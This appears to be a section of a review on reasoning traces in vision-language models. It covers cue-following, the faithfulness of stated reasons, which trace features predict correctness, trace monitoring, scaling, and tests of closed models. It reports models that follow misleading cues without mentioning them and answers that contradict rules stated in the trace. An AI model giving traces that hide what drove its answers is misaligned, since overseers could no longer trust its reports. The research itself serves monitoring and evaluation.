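### Mentioning a cue and following it anyway

A model that mentions a cue might be rejecting it or relying on it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded both whether a model mentioned a cue and whether it chose the wrong option the cue pointed to. They added marks to the image, sometimes with a misleading text hint as well, and kept only questions the model answered correctly without cues. The table gives the number of responses to questions about the colours of polygons and of recoloured objects in photographs.

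| Model and pictures | Cues | Followed, mentioned | Followed, not mentioned | Resisted, mentioned | Resisted, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, polygons | Marks | 4 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, polygons | Marks and text | 43 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, polygons | Marks and text | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, photographs | Marks | 0 | 0 | 12 | 33 |

Adding the text hint made Qwen2.5-VL-7B much more likely to mention the cues and slightly more likely to follow them. Its error rate rose from 88 to 98 percent, while wrong responses that mentioned no cue fell from 80 to 12 percent of all responses. Counting only these would wrongly suggest that the model had become more robust.

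A trace that doesn't mention a cue is just as ambiguous. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the marks on the polygon pictures in 40 of the 43 cases where it did not mention them, while Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks on the photographs in none of 33 such cases.

A trace can also mislead by mentioning only some of the cues behind an answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 49 errors when both the text and the marks were present, and in 35 of them the trace mentioned only the text. The model may not have detected the marks, or it may have detected them without the trace mentioning them.

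Asking for more disclosure didn't reliably help either. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the same model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon pictures, unacknowledged errors fell from six to zero, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer 39 times. On 65 photographs, the rate of unacknowledged errors rose from 83.1 to 95.4 percent.

### Stated reasons that don't determine the answer

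A model's answer can also violate a rule stated in its trace. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked models what share of an object's pixels must be a given colour before the object counts as that colour, then showed them line drawings coloured in to varying degrees. In one trace, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50 percent, described an apple as predominantly white, and called it red. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60 percent of cases when the object had its typical colour.

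The 173 people in the study also departed from their stated thresholds. They said on average that 52 to 60 percent of the pixels should be coloured, depending on when they were asked, but switched at about 26 to 33 percent. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, which the models could estimate accurately. The claim that people follow their own rules, while models do not, depends on that explanation. A clearer difference is that four of the five models sometimes named an object's typical colour when the drawing had no colour, which people never did.

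Models sometimes settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured each model's preferred answer after every step of its trace. For at least half of the questions Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answered correctly, its preferred answer was already the final one before the first step and never changed. The Thinking variant typically settled on correct answers around the sixth step and on wrong answers after the first. Text written after the model had settled didn't change the answer, though it may still describe the evidence accurately.

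Even a trace that includes visual information may not show what the answer was based on. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to include visual information alongside the text of their traces. Corrupting this information barely changed the models' accuracy. They attribute this to a training reward that encouraged including visual information regardless of whether it was correct.

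### Which features of a trace go with correct answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for signs of reliability in ordinary traces instead of planting cues. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from seven vision-language models and eight text-only models, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each behaviour b, they computed

lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

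On the three visual benchmarks, thinking variants expressed doubt in 52 to 85 percent of traces, compared with 7 to 28 percent for instruct variants. Vision-language traces that expressed doubt ended in correct answers 44.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent for those without doubt, a difference of about 16 points.

Calibrated confidence (certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning) had a lift of +72.2 points. Thinking training had a much smaller effect on it than on expressed doubt. In thinking variants, it was 16.5 points more common on MathVista and 6.2 points less common on VisualPuzzles, whose puzzles need little outside knowledge.

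A hard question can produce both doubt and errors, so lift doesn't show that doubt causes errors. To test whether it does, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each MathVista question from two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. Among traces for the same question, those with doubt were 1.7 points less accurate for the Thinking variant and 0.4 points less accurate for the Instruct variant, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Expressed doubt is therefore more a sign that the question is hard than that the particular attempt is bad.

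Calibrated confidence still had an advantage of 18.6 and 34.2 points in this comparison, but the labels are partly circular because GPT-4o was shown the correct answer when it judged whether a model's confidence was justified. The published figures imply that it labelled only about 1 percent of the wrong vision-language answers as calibrated, even though a wrong answer can come with suitably low confidence. The label was also rare among correct answers with faulty reasoning, so it doesn't depend only on correctness, but GPT-4o decided which reasoning was faulty too. The signal would probably be much weaker for a monitor without the correct answer.

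GPT-4o also labelled the traces for three visual failures: hallucination, visual neglect (missing a crucial detail) and language bias (relying on language priors instead of the image). The table gives the percentage of traces with each failure, first for the instruct variants and then for the thinking variants. MMMU tests subject knowledge with images.

| Benchmark | Visual hallucination | Visual neglect | Language bias |
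|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 24.1 → 37.1 | 57.0 → 55.3 | 5.3 → 11.4 |
| MathVista | 11.2 → 14.8 | 36.6 → 20.0 | 14.0 → 8.5 |
| MMMU | 17.9 → 20.8 | 43.5 → 30.6 | 26.2 → 15.8 |

Thinking variants hallucinated more on all three benchmarks but neglected the image less, clearly so on MathVista and MMMU. This conflicts with the idea that thinking generally makes models ignore the image. Some of the extra hallucination may come from longer traces, which contain more claims that could be false.

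The fall in neglect is also uncertain. Thinking variants were more accurate on all three benchmarks, and a judge that can tell an answer is wrong may be more likely to conclude that the model missed something. The checks against other judges and a manual review covered only text-only traces. The paper doesn't list the image among the judge's inputs, although a judge would need it to verify visual claims.

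### What someone monitoring a model can infer

How often a trace refers to the picture is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. In the data from Nyandwi and colleagues, traces that mentioned specific visual details led to correct answers 52.6 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for those that didn't. The accuracy of the details was a much better predictor. Answers were correct 87.8 percent of the time when the details were accurate and 26.9 percent when they weren't, though the judge knew the answers, which probably inflates that gap.

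A monitor can check such details without knowing the correct answer. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had models divide traces into steps that describe the image and steps that reason from it, then compare the descriptions with the image. On 300 samples, Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.93 for identifying descriptions, but only 0.69 for judging whether they were true. Uppaal and colleagues also found correct answers after false descriptions and wrong answers after true ones. The check therefore finds errors in the trace, but it doesn't establish what the answer depended on.

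A statement in the trace that the model is following a hint against its own reading of the image is strong evidence that the hint influenced the answer. A final answer that differs from the result of the trace's calculation is also a useful warning, and a monitor can spot it without knowing what caused the change. But *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found such reversals less often when the cue was visual, so this warning is less useful for visual cues, which traces already tend to omit.

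A coherent trace that describes the image accurately and mentions no cue does not show whether the model based its answer on the image or on the text. To find out, the monitor has to run the model again without the suspect text, or with an image that has a different correct answer, as in the grounding tests described earlier. It then has to compare several answers with the original and changed inputs. Removing suspect text requires some idea of what the influence might be, but changing the image does not.

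## Larger models and the strongest current systems

Most of the experiments used open models with 3 to 38 billion parameters, many of them from 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so some of the reported losses from thinking may be out of date. Increasing model size alone doesn't seem to remove these losses. The largest spatial loss that Kancheti and colleagues found was in a 38-billion-parameter model, and the bigger Thinking models in VisualSwap kept following their earlier reasoning traces.

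### Size within open families

Zhang ran the twin scenes of overlapping shapes on Qwen3-VL Instruct models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The measure was the sensitivity index

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often a model puts the shape in question in front when it really is in front, F is how often it does so when that shape is behind, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

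Writing a reasoning trace lowered d′ at every model size, by 0.44 at 2 billion parameters and 1.96 at 32 billion. The drop at 32 billion overstates the harm, because small changes in accuracy produce large changes in d′ when a model is nearly always right. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points at 32 billion parameters, less than the 8.2 points at 4 billion.

On the balanced set of drawn shapes, writing a reasoning trace lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 96.3 to 90.3 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also lost 5.6 points, but InternVL3.5-38B gained 11.6 because its direct answers mostly followed the unreliable rule that the lower shape is closer. On photographs with pasted objects, Qwen3-VL-32B gained 5.5 points from a trace, and its written relations were more accurate than its direct answers. Whether a model's written relations are more accurate than its direct answers evidently predicts the effect of a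 trace better than its number of parameters does.

### Where a larger model does worse than a smaller one

A larger model isn't always better at reading images in the first place. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared 19 open models from four families on eight benchmarks, with thinking off. They looked for "inverse scaling", which here means that a smaller model beats a larger one from the same family on some type of question. A case needed at least 20 questions and a net lead of at least five:

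net = (only the smaller model is right) − (only the larger model is right)

The smaller model led in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent, while the larger model led by at least five questions in 47.9 percent. In one of the clearest cases of a smaller model leading, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the missing piece of a picture correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the 30B version. The 30B version uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, but the dense 32B model also trailed the 4B model, by 22 percentage points. In comparisons between only the smallest and largest models in each family, the smaller one led in 9 of 666.

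One reason may be that developers enlarge the language model much more than the image encoder. The 8B, 32B and 235B versions of Qwen3-VL all have encoders with about 0.4 billion parameters, and in 72 percent of the cases the two models have encoders of the same size class. The models also differ in their training, so this remains a guess.

Saxena and colleagues then reran both models in every case with a step-by-step prompt. The smaller model kept its lead in 96 of the 375 cases. It did so in 49 percent of cases on MME, which asks mostly perceptual yes-or-no questions, and 42 percent on BLINK, which tests visual perception, often across several images, but 8 percent on MMMU's knowledge questions. Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more when the difficulty is in working with recognised content than in extracting it from the image.

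Some of these leads would have disappeared even without reasoning, because the cases were chosen for a lead in the first run. If two equally good models disagree on 16 questions, the smaller one will have a net lead of at least five about one time in ten by luck. Luck probably explains more of the MMMU cases, because MMMU's subjects average about 59 test questions, compared with 136 per task on BLINK and 170 on MME. That could account for part of the contrast between perception and knowledge. But 18 of the surviving leads remained statistically significant after a correction for the 375 tests, so luck doesn't explain all of them.

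Nyandwi and colleagues also compared how often traces with at least one labelled failure still ended in a correct answer for thinking and instruct variants. On VisualPuzzles, the rate was 23.0 percent for thinking variants and 8.4 percent for instruct variants. On MathVista and MMMU, the rates were within two percentage points of each other. The measure overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses as recoveries. Still, it suggests that thinking training helps models recover from mistakes on some visual tasks but not others.

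### Six closed models

Zhang's November 2026 study is the most direct test of stronger systems. It covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra, Gemini-4-Argon, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4. Five scored at least 99 percent on the ordinary twin scenes, so Zhang made a harder set of 576 questions with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur, noise and distracting shapes. Open models scored close to chance on the harder set.

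The closed models' direct answers were 61 to 97 percent correct on the hard set. Asking for a written trace changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.9 points and never significantly lowered d′. The models still wrote false relations about some pictures they had judged correctly when answering directly (0.5 percent of them for Gemini-4-Argon and 19.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), but the traces corrected about as many other answers.

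This comparison can't show that reasoning is harmless, because at their default settings the models used hidden reasoning on 52 to 100 percent of the "direct" questions, depending on the model and the set. Zhang could switch it off completely in two models. Hidden reasoning lowered d′ from 1.76 to 1.50 for Qwen3.8-Max and raised it from 0.38 to 0.56 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For a model with no bias toward either answer, those changes correspond to a loss and a gain of about 4 points of accuracy. Both 95 percent intervals narrowly exclude zero. Reasoning can therefore still make a strong model less accurate on a simple spatial question.

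Zhang also replaced the pictures with plain grey ones, as Kancheti and colleagues had done with open models. Five of the six closed models each wrote, in at least 99.3 percent of replies, that the shapes were absent. The sixth, Gemini-4-Argon, was the most accurate on real pictures but described faint shapes and their depth order in 9.3 percent of replies on the hard set and 17.3 percent on the balanced set.

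### When the picture contradicts the model's own trace

Zhang tested whether these models check their text against the image, using 150 questions from each set. Each model was given its earlier reply to a question, with the conclusion removed. A new user turn then showed either the original image or its twin and asked for only the option letter. Each model ran at the lowest reasoning setting it accepted. The table gives the twin image effect in points, where 100 means the answer always follows the image.

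| Model | Hard set, direct | Hard set, new trace for each picture | Hard set, old trace kept | Balanced set, direct | Balanced set, old trace kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 93.3 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 58.0 | 1.3 | 99.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 21.3 | 2.7 | 76.0 | 12.8 |
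| HY4 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 4.1 | 76.7 | 10.7 |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new picture as closely as if the old trace weren't there. The other three followed their text, much like the open models. A stricter rule for deleting conclusions raised their effects on the balanced set to between 21 and 25 points, still far below the effects for their direct answers.

Qwen3.8-Max read the balanced pictures almost perfectly when it answered directly but made almost no use of them once its own text was in the conversation, so poor perception doesn't explain the split.

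A second look can make a model's answer depend on the picture without making it correct. Claude Opus 5.5 had written a false relation about 17 of the hard pictures. For these, the image effect was −52.9 points, so the model gave the first picture's correct answer more often when it saw the twin than when it saw the first picture. It apparently misread the depth order in both.

### What hidden reasoning at the answer step might add

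Zhang's experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models. The three models that followed their text were the three that Zhang queried with reasoning off. Claude Opus 5.5 used hidden reasoning on every twin, even at its lowest setting, and GPT-6-Astra did so on 145 of the 150 twins in the hard set. Gemini-4-Argon doesn't report whether it reasons. The two groups also come from different developers, and the models that followed the picture were more accurate on the hard set.

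Hidden reasoning could plausibly explain the difference. A model that must give a letter at once has only its old description and whatever it takes from the image in a single step. A model that reasons first can write a new description of the current picture and answer from that instead. If so, the stronger models may rely on written statements just as much as the open ones, but write a new one before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 explicitly noted a correction in 33 percent of its replies to twins on the balanced set and 8 percent on the hard set.

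GPT-6-Astra's results are mixed evidence for this. In the five hard pairs where it used no reasoning, it gave the same answer to both pictures. In 59 balanced pairs without reasoning, it followed the picture every time. Evidently, reasoning isn't always necessary when the picture is easy to read. But the model chose when to skip reasoning, so the pairs with and without it may differ in difficulty.

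The missing experiment is simple. Someone could keep the old traces of Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and repeat the answer step with reasoning on. If the models then followed the twin, reasoning would be sufficient to restore the image's influence in those models. If they didn't, the explanation would have to lie in their training or abilities. (The closed models that resisted false captions in the tests by Zhao and colleagues also reasoned before answering.)

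### Easy questions that the strongest models still miss

Drawn shapes are a narrow test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, 316 of them with images. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The main score is the probability that four answers drawn for each variant, 16 in all, are all correct:

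family score = Π_j C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c_j is the number of correct answers out of six on variant j. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of single attempts correctly and had the highest family score, 92.4 percent.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, while 58 percent of the questions included images. Misjudging a position, direction or path caused 31 percent of the errors, and miscounting caused 23 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72 percent of wrong answers to perception. In another 8 percent of wrong answers, models solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, so priors still mislead the newest systems.

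Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at low and high reasoning effort. The table gives family scores in percent, from low effort to the highest effort tested.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Spatial and positional | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 → 98.3 | 72.3 → 90.1 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2 → 96.0 | 62.3 → 85.6 | 84.3 → 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8 → 97.5 | 81.5 → 86.4 | 81.8 → 77.3 |
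| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 → 97.5 | 67.9 → 73.1 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 → 93.3 | 50.4 → 62.4 | 62.1 → 47.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 53.8 → 74.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8 → 75.2 | 50.8 → 55.8 | 51.9 → 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 22.1 → 56.8 | 35.9 → 55.7 |

More reasoning effort raised the average score across all 18 models by 23.2 points on mathematics and algorithms, 14.7 on spatial and positional questions, and 3.8 on vision. The score for counting objects rose by only 1.9 points. On vision, eight models scored lower with more effort, though most of these drops were small. The spatial gain contrasts with the losses in older open models, but some of the spatial questions are text-only and require tracking positions through a series of moves.

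The largest drop, 14.2 points for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, could come from a small decline in the accuracy of single answers. If every answer were independent and equally likely to be correct, a fall from 97.1 to 95.5 percent would be enough to produce it. The model's high-effort score is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 61 percent, because there are only 51 vision families.

Low effort still allowed some reasoning, so it differs from direct answering. Most models thought briefly, and even those with no reported thinking could still write out steps in their visible replies. Kelly and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.6 Flash at a minimal setting, where it used no thinking tokens and its vision score was 14.9 percent. The score about doubled to 30.5 percent at low effort. High effort used more than three times as many thinking tokens on average as low effort but did not improve the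 score, which was 29.2 percent.
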